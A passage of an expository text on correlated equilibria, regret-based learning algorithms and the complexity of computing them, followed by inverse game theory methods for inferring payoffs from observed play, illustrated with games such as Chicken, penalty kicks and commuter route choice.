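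Each driver's instruction has to be private. If the drivers knew each other's instructions, each would go whenever both were supposed to stop. A signal that everybody sees can only lead the players to one Nash equilibrium or another. An ordinary traffic light, which lets each driver go half the time, gives each an average payoff of 4.5, slightly less than the mixed equilibrium does.

### The inequalities

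Let ψ(j, b) be the probability that the mediator tells a player to play j and the others to play b, and let u be that player's payoff. The distribution ψ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every pair of that player's actions j and k,

Σ_b ψ(j, b) × [u(j, b) − u(k, b)] ≥ 0.

In words, a player who hears j can't gain by playing k instead. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the instruction, so there is only one inequality for each player and each alternative k:

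Σ_j Σ_b ψ(j, b) × [u(j, b) − u(k, b)] ≥ 0.

Summing the first kind of inequality over j gives the second, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

In Chicken, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide, because a driver who always goes departs from the instructions only when told to stop. The two can differ when there is a third action. Suppose a driver can also brake so late that the tyres screech, which is the same as stopping except that it lowers that driver's payoff by 0.5. The mediator tosses a coin to decide who goes and who screeches. Each driver averages (7 + 1.5)/2 = 4.25 by obeying, compared with 4 for always stopping and 3.5 for always going, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But screeching is strictly dominated, meaning that stopping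 normally is always better, and no correlated equilibrium uses a strictly dominated action. In *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) attribute the weakness of the coarse notion to the fact that it ignores what an instruction reveals about the other players' actions.

### From a linear program to the ellipsoid against hope

Both sets of inequalities are linear in ψ, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, or the one with the highest total payoff. The program has one unknown probability for each joint action. Chicken has only four, and a game between two players with 1,000 actions each has a million, which is still manageable. But a game with 50 players and two actions each has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, although there are only 100 inequalities.

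A payoff table for that game would be just as long, so analysts describe large games by rules instead. In a congestion game, for example, the delay on each road depends only on how many drivers use it. *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) gives a method for computing a correlated equilibrium of such games without listing the joint actions.

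Their method works on the program's dual, which has one unknown for each player and each ordered pair of that player's actions, measuring the player's tendency to switch from the first action to the second. The dual requires that at every joint action these switches would gain the players at least 1 in total. It has a solution only if the game has no correlated equilibrium. Every game has one, so any search for a solution must fail. The method searches anyway and builds an equilibrium from the failed attempts, which is why it is called "ellipsoid against hope".

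1. Start with a large ellipsoid in the space of possible tendencies, and test the point at its centre.
2. For each player, find the action probabilities that the switching would leave unchanged. If a driver switches from stop to go twice as readily as from go to stop, these are 1/3 for stop and 2/3 for go. Switching then gains nothing on average, so the centre can't meet the dual's requirement at every joint action.
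3. This failure rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. Enclose the rest in a smaller one and repeat, until the region is too small to contain a solution.
4. Each failure has produced one set of independent strategies. Solve a small linear program to find a mixture of these sets that is a correlated equilibrium.

To use the result, a mediator draws one set of strategies from the mixture and then draws each player's action separately. The method needs only the players' expected payoffs when they act independently. In a congestion game, these can be computed from the probability that a given number of drivers choose each road.

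Rounding errors could prevent the original version of the method from finding an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed this in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. The 2026 tutorial *Ellipsoid Against Hope* compares the method with learning. The method's running time grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error, while standard learning methods need about 1/ε² rounds.

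### Learning instead of a mediator

Suppose the drivers play many rounds without a mediator, and an analyst records how often each joint action occurs. If these frequencies replace ψ, a player's average regret for not always playing k is the negative of the left side of the coarse inequality. So if every player's average regret is at most ε, the frequencies satisfy every coarse inequality to within ε. The analyst has to keep the joint record because it preserves which actions happened together, whereas the players' separate average strategies were enough in two-player zero-sum games. With the joint record, the argument works for any number of players.

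Correlated equilibrium corresponds to a stricter measure, swap regret. This is how much a player could have gained by changing their past actions according to one fixed rule, such as "stop normally whenever I screeched". If two drivers take turns going and screeching, the best single action would have earned each 0.25 less per round than they got, so they have no ordinary regret. Their swap regret is 0.25 per round, since each could have gained 0.5 in the half of the rounds when they screeched. When every player's swap regret tends to zero, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

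*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gives a rule that achieves this. It resembles the regret matching used for poker, but compares each alternative only with the player's last action. Suppose driver 1 has stopped in six of the past ten rounds, including the latest, and driver 2 stopped in five of those six. If driver 1 had gone in all six, it would have gained 1 in five of them and lost 2 in the other, a net gain of 3, or 0.3 per round over the ten rounds. Driver 1 now goes with a probability proportional to 0.3, for example 0.3/15 = 0.02, and otherwise stops again. Players need to know their own payoffs and the history of play, but not anyone else's payoffs.

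If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the joint actions converge with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily to any single one. Unless play settles on a Nash equilibrium in which no one randomises, the frequencies keep moving slightly outside the set. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, extended the result to players who see only the payoffs they receive and don't know how many others are playing.

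### Removing swap regret faster

With N actions, standard algorithms bring ordinary regret down to ε in about log N/ε² rounds. Until 2023, the best algorithms for swap regret needed about N times as many. This made them impractical for poker, where N is the enormous number of complete plans a player could follow.

Two teams independently closed much of this gap. Dagan and colleagues' algorithm, TreeSwap, takes any learner that gets ordinary regret down to ε in M rounds and runs d copies of it at different speeds. The slowest copy keeps each strategy for M^(d−1) rounds, the next for M^(d−2), and so on down to a copy that changes strategy every round. Each copy restarts whenever the next slower one changes strategy. In every round, the player mixes the d current strategies equally.

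Over any stretch of rounds in which one copy keeps its strategy fixed, no swap rule could make that strategy earn more than the best single action. The next faster copy learns during exactly those rounds, so it earns within ε of that best action. A copy's swap regret is therefore at most ε plus the amount by which the next faster copy outperforms it. These differences mostly cancel when averaged over all the copies, which leaves a total swap regret of at most ε + 1/d after M^d rounds.

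The number of rounds now depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, but it grows exponentially in 1/ε. For a swap regret of 0.2 with a million actions, and leaving out constant factors, the old methods need about 3 × 10⁸ rounds and TreeSwap about 10³¹. With 10¹⁰⁰ actions, the old methods need about 10¹⁰⁴ rounds and TreeSwap about 10⁴⁴. The improvement is thus mainly theoretical, though it settled a long-standing question. For any fixed error, there is now an algorithm that finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game in time polynomial in the size of the tree. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) reached the same result with a very similar algorithm.

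Both teams also proved that some such exponential growth is unavoidable when there are very many actions. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) sharpened this for extensive-form games by proving that any learner, even with unlimited computing power, needs exponentially many rounds to push swap regret below a certain power of 1/d, where d is now the dimension of the strategy space. Whether some other kind of algorithm could find such precise equilibria quickly is still open.

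### The best equilibrium is harder to find

The ellipsoid method finds a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in congestion games and most of the other large games they studied. One of their proofs turns a 3-SAT formula into a game with a player for each variable and a player for each condition. A variable player chooses true or false and always earns 0. A condition player names one of the variables in the condition, and earns 1 if that variable's value satisfies it. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, every condition player can earn 1, and that outcome is an equilibrium because nobody could do better. Otherwise, at least one condition player earns 0 in every outcome, so the highest total payoff shows whether the formula can be satisfied.

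The problem is easy in anonymous games, and in games where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours in a tree-like network.

### When players choose from a continuum

In October 2026, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* showed that finding even one correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The result concerns games in which each player chooses a point in a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, such as the set of ways to divide a fleet of lorries among routes.

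The proof uses an imitation game. Player 1 chooses a point x and tries to match player 2's point y, while player 2 tries to match f(x) for a function f. In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, both choose the same point, and it is a fixed point of f, which is hard to find. In a correlated equilibrium, each player only needs to match the average of their target, given their instruction. The points played form what the paper calls a fixed set, in which every point is a weighted average of values that f takes on the set. For example, suppose f doubles a number between −1 and 1 and limits the result to the same range. Then {−1/2, 1/2} is a fixed set, although neither point is a fixed point. The point 1/2 is three quarters of f(1/2) = 1 plus one quarter of f(−1/2) = −1, and −1/2 works the same way.

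To recover a fixed point, the proof slows f down so that it moves each point only a small fraction of the way to its destination. A short cycle of these small steps stays within a tiny region, where f moves all points by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. Since the steps of a cycle sum to zero, f must barely move any of these points, so they are nearly fixed. For fixed sets in general, the proof uses several slowed-down copies of f at different speeds and requires the same averaging weights to work for all of them. GPT-6 Astra supplied this multi-speed argument.

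The hardness result applies when the error must be small relative to the number of joint strategies that the equilibrium may use. If a larger error is acceptable, applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point gives an ε-approximate fixed set. Fast algorithms also exist if players may consider only simple deviations, such as linear functions of their instructions.

### Groups that deviate together

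Nash and correlated equilibria only rule out profitable deviations by one player at a time. An equilibrium that also rules out profitable deviations by groups may not exist. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 1 while the other gets 0. If a plan ever has a player cooperate, that player gains by defecting instead. If both always defect, they gain by switching to cooperation together.

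*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead looks for the plan that makes the largest average gain of any deviating group as small as possible. Here the best plan is to toss a coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates, which gives each an average of 0.5. A player who ignores the coin and always defects gains 0.1, and if both switch to cooperating, each also gains 0.1. If the plan were for both to always defect, each could gain 0.4 by switching to cooperation together.

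In games with many players, approximating this smallest gain closely is NP-hard even when only single players can deviate. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in how far the network of players' interactions is from being a tree.

### Do these equilibria predict better than Nash?

One objection to correlated equilibrium is that most games have no mediator. Hart and Mas-Colell reply that people usually have plenty of signals to act on, and that a shared history can coordinate players who learn. This explains how play can become correlated, but learning leads to correlated equilibrium in the long-run frequencies of play, not necessarily in any single round.

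The argument for using these concepts to predict play depends on how easily players can reach them. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." Peng and Rubinstein cite a line of results showing that no efficient learning process always reaches a Nash equilibrium. By contrast, players with low swap regret reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in every finite game, whatever algorithms they use. The October 2026 result weakens this argument for games with rich strategy sets, where precise correlated equilibria are also hard to find.

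Correlated equilibrium also gives a much vaguer forecast. In the Nash equilibria of Chicken, the drivers crash either never or one time in nine. Correlated equilibrium allows any crash rate up to one in five, with a combined payoff anywhere from 7.2 to 10.5. An analyst who assumes only that the drivers learn can rely on these bounds, but can't narrow them without knowing more about how they learn. The evidence from penalty kicks doesn't favour either concept, because that game's only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium.

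Coarse correlated equilibrium is even vaguer, because it allows the screeching drivers. Learning rules can eliminate such senseless behavior even though the definition allows it. Under the regret matching used for poker, the running total for screeching falls behind the total for stopping by 0.5 every round. The total for stopping grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the total for screeching eventually becomes permanently negative and the driver gives up screeching.

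Low ordinary regret has other problems that are harder to dismiss. Anagnostides and colleagues note that sellers whose ordinary regret vanishes can still collude on high prices, and that requiring low swap regret can help prevent this. Peng and Rubinstein add that a strategic opponent can manipulate some simple learners with low ordinary regret, while learners with low swap regret resist it.

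## The set of games that explains observed play

The inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium,

Σ_b ψ(j, b) × [u(j, b) − u(k, b)] ≥ 0,

multiply the probabilities ψ of joint actions by the differences between a player's payoffs u for playing j and for playing k. An analyst who knows the payoffs can treat them as linear inequalities in the probabilities. An analyst who has watched the game knows the probabilities instead, and can treat the same lines as linear inequalities in the payoffs. The payoffs that satisfy every one of them are exactly those that rationalise the play. This also covers Nash equilibria, which are a special case.

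If two sets of payoffs satisfy the inequalities, so does any weighted average of them or any positive multiple of either. So if one set of payoffs explains the observed play, infinitely many others usually do too.

### The kick game in reverse

Suppose an analyst has seen enough penalties to know that the kicker goes left half the time and the keeper dives left a third of the time, but has no record of the goals. The kicker's payoffs are four unknown numbers.

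| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | a | b |
| Kicker shoots right | c | d |

The kicker uses both sides, so both must earn the same against this keeper. This gives a/3 + 2b/3 = c/3 + 2d/3, or a + 2b = c + 2d. If the analyst knows that the game is zero-sum, the keeper's indifference gives a second equation, a + c = b + d. The solutions are

a = v − 2k, b = v + k, c = v + 2k, d = v − k,

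where v is the kicker's average payoff and k can be any number. The original scoring probabilities correspond to v = 0.8 and k = 0.1. Changing v adds a constant to all four payoffs, and changing k stretches or shrinks the differences between them.

A negative k reverses those differences. With v = 0.8 and k = −0.1, the payoffs are 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, so the kicker does better when the keeper guesses correctly. Going left with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3 remains an equilibrium, because both conditions are equations, which still hold when every sign changes.

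Anyone who has seen a penalty can rule out a negative k, but the size of k is harder to guess and affects forecasts. Suppose again that an injury lowers c by 0.2. In the equilibrium of the new game, the kicker shoots right with probability 3k/(6k − 0.2). This is 75% if k = 0.1, 86% if k = 0.08, and 60% if k = 0.2 (which requires a lower v, such as 0.5). All three games fit the kicks before the injury equally well.

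Without the zero-sum assumption, the kicker's payoffs obey only the first equation. The keeper's four payoffs also obey one equation, so two equations restrict eight unknowns. The frequencies are then consistent even with a keeper who has taken a bribe and has exactly the same payoffs as the kicker, so we can't tell from the frequencies alone whether the players are opponents. The kicker and the bribed keeper would do better to agree on a shot to the right and a dive to the left, which scores every time, but the mixed strategies are still an equilibrium of their game.

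The game in which every payoff is zero fits any play at all, because nobody can ever gain by deviating.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some of this ambiguity makes no difference to how people play. Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, call two games equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that depend only on what the other players do. Suppose the kicker enjoys watching the keeper dive left. The kicker can't influence the dive, so this extra payoff never changes the best shot. Equivalent games have the same best responses, and therefore the same Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) uses the same transformations to identify games that are equivalent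 to zero-sum games.

In the kick game, almost all the ambiguity is of this harmless kind. With one equation on the kicker's four payoffs, three quantities remain free to vary, namely an amount added for each of the keeper's two dives and a multiplier. The kicker's best responses would change only if the multiplier were zero or negative. The observed play shows that shooting left instead of right loses the kicker twice as much when the keeper dives left as it gains when the keeper dives right.

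In larger games, observed play leaves many more of the payoffs undetermined. If two players have n actions each and use all of them, equilibrium puts n − 1 equations on each player's n² payoffs. Changing n + 1 of the remaining free quantities gives an equivalent game, which leaves n² − 2n others. With ten actions, nine equations restrict a player's 100 payoffs. Of the 91 free quantities, 11 give equivalent games and 80 affect how the player would respond to an opponent who played differently. Even a perfect record of one equilibrium in such a game is little help in predicting play under new conditions.

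### One decision-maker

Economists faced the same problem when they studied shoppers. In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) trace the idea of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the shopper reveals a preference for the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out exactly when a finite list of purchases fits some consistent set of preferences.

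Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that any list of purchases fits a shopper who is equally happy with every basket. This shopper corresponds to the all-zero game. Afriat's theorem rules this shopper out by assuming that some slightly different basket is always better, which is true if the shopper always wants more. Under that assumption, some set of preferences explains the purchases if and only if they contain no cycle in which the shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and so on back to A, and at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought instead.

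Suppose that apples cost €1 and loaves €2 in week 1, and the prices are the other way round in week 2. The shopper buys one apple and four loaves in week 1, and four apples and one loaf in week 2. Each basket costs €9 when the shopper buys it, although the other would have cost €6. Afriat's theorem turns the test into linear inequalities. It looks for a utility u for each week's basket and a positive number λ for each week, the value of an extra euro, such that

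u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ × (6 − 9) and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂ × (6 − 9).

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible, so no such preferences explain these purchases. A linear program can apply this test to a list of purchases of any length.

Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from behaviour, the rewards of an agent whose choices also affect the situations it faces later, such as a helicopter pilot. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards that make an observed way of behaving optimal. There were usually a great many, so they proposed rules for choosing one, such as preferring rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

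Later researchers estimated the whole set instead and put off choosing from it. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data this takes. In their setting, the agent's own behaviour matters only through which actions it ever takes, not how often it takes them, because any action an optimal agent takes is optimal, whether its probability is 1% or 99%. In a game, the frequencies carry more information because they affect the other players' incentives. For example, how often the keeper dives left is evidence about the kicker's payoffs.

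### Large games with short descriptions

If 50 drivers choose between two roads, the payoff table is too long to write down, so an analyst can't treat every entry as an unknown. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, study succinct games, in which a short list of numbers determines the payoffs. In their formulation, each joint action triggers certain outcomes, and a player's payoff is the sum of the values they attach to those outcomes. For the drivers, an outcome is a road and its number of users, such as "highway, 30 cars". With two roads and 50 possible counts, each driver has 100 unknown values.

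Suppose there are only two drivers, who independently take the highway with probability 3/4 and a back road otherwise. A driver on the highway meets the other one there three times out of four, and a driver on the back road is alone there three times out of four. Each driver uses both roads, so

¼ v(highway, 1) + ¾ v(highway, 2) = ¾ v(back road, 1) + ¼ v(back road, 2).

If drivers care only about travel time, times of 20 and 28 minutes on the highway and 24 and 32 on the back road satisfy this, because both sides average 26 minutes. Many other times satisfy it too.

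Payoffs are sums of outcome values, so the equilibrium conditions are linear in those values. The coefficients are hard to compute because each one adds up the probabilities of an enormous number of joint actions. For a driver who compares the highway with the back road, the coefficient of "highway, 30 cars" is the probability that exactly 29 of the other 49 drivers take the highway. A computer can find it by adding the drivers one at a time and updating the probability of each count. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give similar shortcuts for several other families of games, including network games, where payoffs depend only on the players' own actions and those of their neighbours, and games about scheduling jobs on shared machines.

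This leads to a linear program of manageable size. For each player, the unknowns are the outcome values, with one inequality for each ordered pair of the player's actions and one equation requiring the values to sum to 1. The analyst can add an objective to express a preference among the solutions, but does not need one to find a solution.

The final equation rules out the all-zero answer and fixes the scale, but it still allows some useless answers. In the kick game, payoffs of 1/4 in every cell sum to 1, but the kicker doesn't care what happens. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest excluding such answers by allowing no negative values and choosing the values with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. But four payoffs of 1/4 are as even as possible, so this rule would select the answer they want to exclude. Another condition in their paper does work. It requires each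 player to face at least one situation where switching actions changes their payoff.

### Why explaining is easier than predicting

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, but finding payoffs that rationalise a given equilibrium takes only a linear program. In the inverse problem, the analyst can read the supports from the record of play instead of searching for them. With three or more players, computing an equilibrium also involves products of unknown probabilities, which are all known in the inverse problem.

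The inverse problem is also easier because any payoffs that fit the observed play solve it, and in most games many do. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that experimenters use their method to check whether any payoffs are consistent with the data, but this check has little power when the data come from a single game.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that the problem is NP-hard if the analyst must find the game's structure, such as who affects whom, as well as its payoffs. Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a set of observed games, one for each clause. Each variable has a player who chooses true or false and has the same payoffs in every game. A dummy player has a single action. In each game, the dummy is linked to one of the clause's three variable players and may change that player's payoffs, but the analyst doesn't know which player it is linked to.

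1. In the games whose conditions mention a variable, its player chooses the value that satisfies the condition.
2. In the other games, where the player can't have a link, the player chooses true once and false every other time. Both choices are optimal only if true and false pay the same without a link.
3. Players may not be indifferent in every situation, so each one must strictly prefer true or false when linked, and must prefer the same value in every game.

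The analyst can therefore explain the play only by linking, in each game, a variable whose preferred value satisfies the condition. These preferred values solve the formula. With 100 conditions there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations of links, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A linear program can quickly check any one combination, but no known method quickly finds one that works.

### Working from a finite record

Estimates from a limited number of rounds can be misleading. If a keeper dives left with probability 1/3, about one in ten samples of 100 kicks will include at least 40 dives to the left. An analyst who saw 40 and estimated the probability as 0.4 would conclude that the kicker's two payoff gaps are in the ratio 3 to 2 instead of 2 to 1.

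Barbara and colleagues ask how many rounds it takes to estimate the feasible payoff set, the set of all payoffs that rationalise the play. They consider two players with n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. An estimated set is accurate to within ε if every game in either set has a game in the other whose payoffs all differ from its own by at most ε. Missing even one corner of the true set makes the estimate inaccurate.

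When the players are in an exact equilibrium, no number of rounds is always enough to recover the set of games that explains their play. If a keeper always dives left and the kicker always shoots right, the kicker's payoff for shooting right must be at least as high as for shooting left. If the kicker shoots left even once in a thousand kicks, the two payoffs must be equal. The set of games that explains the first case includes one where left has a payoff of −1 and right has a payoff of 1. The nearest game in the set for the second case has a payoff of 0 for both, so the two sets are a distance of 1 apart.

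To tell these kickers apart, the analyst has to see a shot to the left. If the kicker shoots left with probability one in a thousand, the analyst needs about 3,000 kicks for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the probability is one in a million, the analyst needs about three million. The probability can be as small as we like, so no fixed number of kicks is enough for every kicker.

Barbara and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the players use each action either never or with probability at least π. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is then

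log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The first term is the time it takes to see every action that the players use, and the second is the time it takes to measure the frequencies accurately. With ten actions, π = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the terms are about 300 and 1,300. Halving ε would quadruple the second term.

A simple method achieves this rate by returning all the games for which the observed frequencies are an equilibrium. Once the analyst has seen every action played, a small error in the keeper's frequencies requires only a proportionally small change in the kicker's payoffs. The same rates hold for zero-sum games, although the proof is harder because one set of payoffs has to satisfy both players' conditions.

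Suppose instead that the players are only in an α-approximate equilibrium, so that each could gain at most α by deviating. The sudden jump then disappears. A kicker who wastes one kick in a thousand on a bad shot loses little on average, so this behaviour fits almost the same payoffs as never taking that shot. But the number of rounds is now about

(n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α)

when ε is small. With α = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, this comes to 130,000.

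The extra factor of 1/α comes from actions with probabilities close to α. Suppose again that the keeper always dives left. A kicker who shoots left 0.5% of the time could lose up to 2 on each of those shots, the largest loss possible, without exceeding the allowed average of 0.01. If the kicker shoots left 0.65% of the time, the largest allowed loss on each of those shots is about 1.54. An analyst therefore has to tell 0.5% from 0.65%, which takes more than 10,000 kicks for 95% confidence.

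An analyst who believes the players are in an exact equilibrium can still estimate the set for some positive α. That set is larger than necessary, but the analyst can learn it, and it certainly contains the true payoffs. All these results assume that the players repeat the same mixed strategies in every round, so they don't cover players who are still learning.

### Narrowing the set

Knowing the structure of the game can shrink the set considerably. In the kick game, assuming the game is zero-sum reduces the free quantities from six to two. Kuleshov and Schrijvers' program can include other linear restrictions, such as that a job takes the same time on a machine no matter who is waiting for it.

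But a restriction can make the set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues show this for agents whose rewards depend only on the situation they reach. For example, a traveller always takes the first of two roads, and the second leads to town A or town B with equal probability. If the first road leads to A with probability 50.1%, the traveller must like A at least as much as B, but if the probability is 49.9%, they must like B at least as much as A. A tiny error in the estimated probability can therefore reverse the conclusion. Without the restriction, the traveller might simply enjoy the first road, and similar estimates of the probabilities give similar sets of rewards.

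Observing several related games helps because each one adds inequalities on the same unknowns. Kuleshov and Schrijvers' example is a road network in which some roads close on certain days. Two observations can also refute a model. Suppose the keeper dives left a third of the time in one season and half the time in the next, while the kicker mixes in both and has the same payoffs throughout. Then a + 2b = c + 2d in the first season and a + b = c + d in the second, so a = c and b = d. The kicker would have to be indifferent between left and right whatever the keeper did, and an analyst who finds that absurd must conclude that something in the model is wrong.

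A change of known size is more useful. Suppose training records show that the injury lowers c by 0.2, and the kicker then starts shooting right three quarters of the time. Then (3k − 0.2)/(6k − 0.2) must equal 1/4, so k = 0.1. The second observation therefore determines both the size and the sign of k, though not v.

Measuring payoffs directly can settle the rest. Barbara and colleagues mention early work in which the analyst observed the players' payoffs for a sample of joint actions and fitted a function to them, without inferring anything from equilibrium. In the zero-sum kick game, even a few measurements can be enough. The overall scoring rate gives v = 0.8. If match records also show that the kicker always scores when shooting right as the keeper dives left, then 0.8 + 2k = 1, so k = 0.1 and the other three scoring probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7.

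## Choosing one game from the set

An analyst who needs a forecast usually has to pick one of the games that explain the observed play. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing, and each adds an assumption that the data alone don't support.

Suppose two drivers commute every day. The highway has a €6 toll and takes 20 minutes if one of them uses it, or 30 minutes if both do. The back road is free and always takes 40 minutes. Every day driver 1 takes the highway and driver 2 takes the back road. Assume that both care only about time and money, and that they place the same value on a minute.

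- Driver 1 pays €6 to save 20 minutes, so a minute is worth at least 30 cents.
- Driver 2 could save 10 minutes for €6 and doesn't, so a minute is worth at most 60 cents.

Every value in this range rationalises the play.

### Maximum entropy

Waugh and colleagues assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as minutes and euros, with the same unknown weights for everyone. Their method, inverse correlated equilibrium, looks for a distribution over joint actions that gives players no more regret than the observed play, whatever the weights are, so it doesn't have to choose the weights first. If the players had little regret under their true weights, they also have little under the predicted distribution.

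A computer can't check every possible set of weights, but it can check an equivalent condition. The condition uses the average change in each feature for each switch from one action to another. When driver 1 switches to the back road, the trip takes 20 minutes more and costs €6 less. When driver 2 switches to the highway, it takes 10 minutes less and costs €6 more. The other two switches change nothing, because they start from roads that the drivers never take. A forecast meets the condition exactly when the changes for each of its switches are a weighted average of the observed ones. If the changes for one switch were not such an average, some set of weights would make that switch more tempting than any switch in the observed play.

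In the example, the condition rules out both drivers choosing the same road, but allows any mixture of "only driver 1 on the highway" and "only driver 2 on the highway". The method then chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, which here gives the two outcomes equal probability. That is a poor forecast for commuters who never swap roads. Waugh and colleagues also describe a stricter condition, called regret matching (not the learning rule of that name), which requires each switch to produce the same average changes as in the observed play. Under that condition, driver 1 keeps the highway.

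The optimisation problem is convex, and its solution has a simple form. The probability of a joint action a is proportional to

exp(−Σ_f r_f(a)),

where r_f(a) is what a player would gain from switch f at a, under weights that the optimisation finds for that switch. Joint actions that would leave players with a lot of regret are therefore unlikely. Entropy is a reasonable tie-breaker because, among all forecasts that meet the condition, this one has the smallest worst-case log loss, a penalty that grows as the forecast gives less probability to what actually happens.

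In a simulated test of inverse correlated equilibrium, seven drivers each chose among four routes, which makes 16,384 joint actions. The drivers cared mostly about travel time and a little about fuel, and they played a correlated equilibrium. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. With few observations, it beat a logistic model of the outcomes' features and a method that treated each driver as a lone decision-maker. Counting how often each joint action occurred did better only after about 10,000 observations, because it has to estimate thousands of probabilities. The method needs only the average changes in four features for 84 route switches.

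Counting does not help when the game changes, so the comparison on four altered games includes only the logistic model. The table shows the log loss, which was about 6.8 for a uniform guess and 2.7 for the true distribution.

| Change | Logistic model | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

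These results are encouraging, but the simulated drivers had payoffs of exactly the form that the method assumes.

In a new game, there may be no forecast with low regret under every set of weights. If the toll in the example falls to €5, driver 2 should join the highway if a minute is worth more than 50 cents and stay off it if a minute is worth less. Both cases fit the old play, so no single forecast has low regret in both. Waugh and colleagues therefore penalize violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, which amounts to limiting the size of the weights.

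### The middle of the cone

A graph can show the possible weights, with the weight on minutes along one axis and the weight on euros along the other. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which choices are best, so each candidate is a ray from the origin, and the rays that fit the play form a wedge. With more features the wedge becomes a cone, and each alternative that a player turned down cuts off one side of it.

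Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, choose the ray whose angle to the nearest side of the set is largest. They call this ray the incenter, and it is the axis of the widest round cone that fits inside the set. Errors in the data tilt the sides, and the incenter stays in the set under larger tilts than any other ray.

In the toll example, the incenter bisects the wedge, which gives 44 cents a minute. But angles depend on units, so if the analyst measures money in cents instead of euros, the incenter gives 40 cents a minute. With a toll of €4.20, driver 2 would join the highway at 44 cents a minute but not at 40. An analyst should therefore put the features on comparable scales before using this rule, and the choice of scale is an assumption.

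Computing the incenter means finding the smallest weights at which the observed action beats each alternative by a margin proportional to how much the alternative changes the features. When players choose from a continuous range, there are infinitely many alternatives, so Cui and colleagues minimise a loss that measures the worst shortfall from this margin. Minimising this loss also gives an answer when no weights fit the data exactly.

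They tested the method on simulated companies that compete on price or quantity, with 50 random games of each kind and 500 observed equilibria per game. One version also used the fact that the game was monotone, a property that helps make its equilibrium unique. The table shows the average errors of that version and of the best rival method.

| | Error in payoff weights | Error in predicted quantities |
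|---|---|---|
| Incenter, monotone game | 0.562 | 1.245 |
| Best rival method | 1.089 | 3.203 |

These figures are for competition on quantity. The plain incenter also outperformed the other methods in both kinds of game, but by a smaller margin, so some of the improvement comes from the extra knowledge.

More data would not have removed the error in the weights. In the price game, each company's sales depend linearly on its own price, its rival's price and an economic indicator, which gives four unknown numbers per company. As long as prices are not at a limit, both equilibrium prices are linear in the indicator, so all 500 observations lie on one straight line. Two points determine a line, so the observations give only two equations for each company's four unknowns.

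### Variational inequalities

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, developed an earlier method for continuous choices. Let x be the list of all the players' choices. For each choice, let f(x) contain the rate at which the player's payoff rises with that choice, with a minus sign. A variational inequality asks for a feasible x* such that

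f(x*) · (x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

In words, no player can raise their own payoff by a small feasible move from x*. If each player's payoff is concave in their own choice, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

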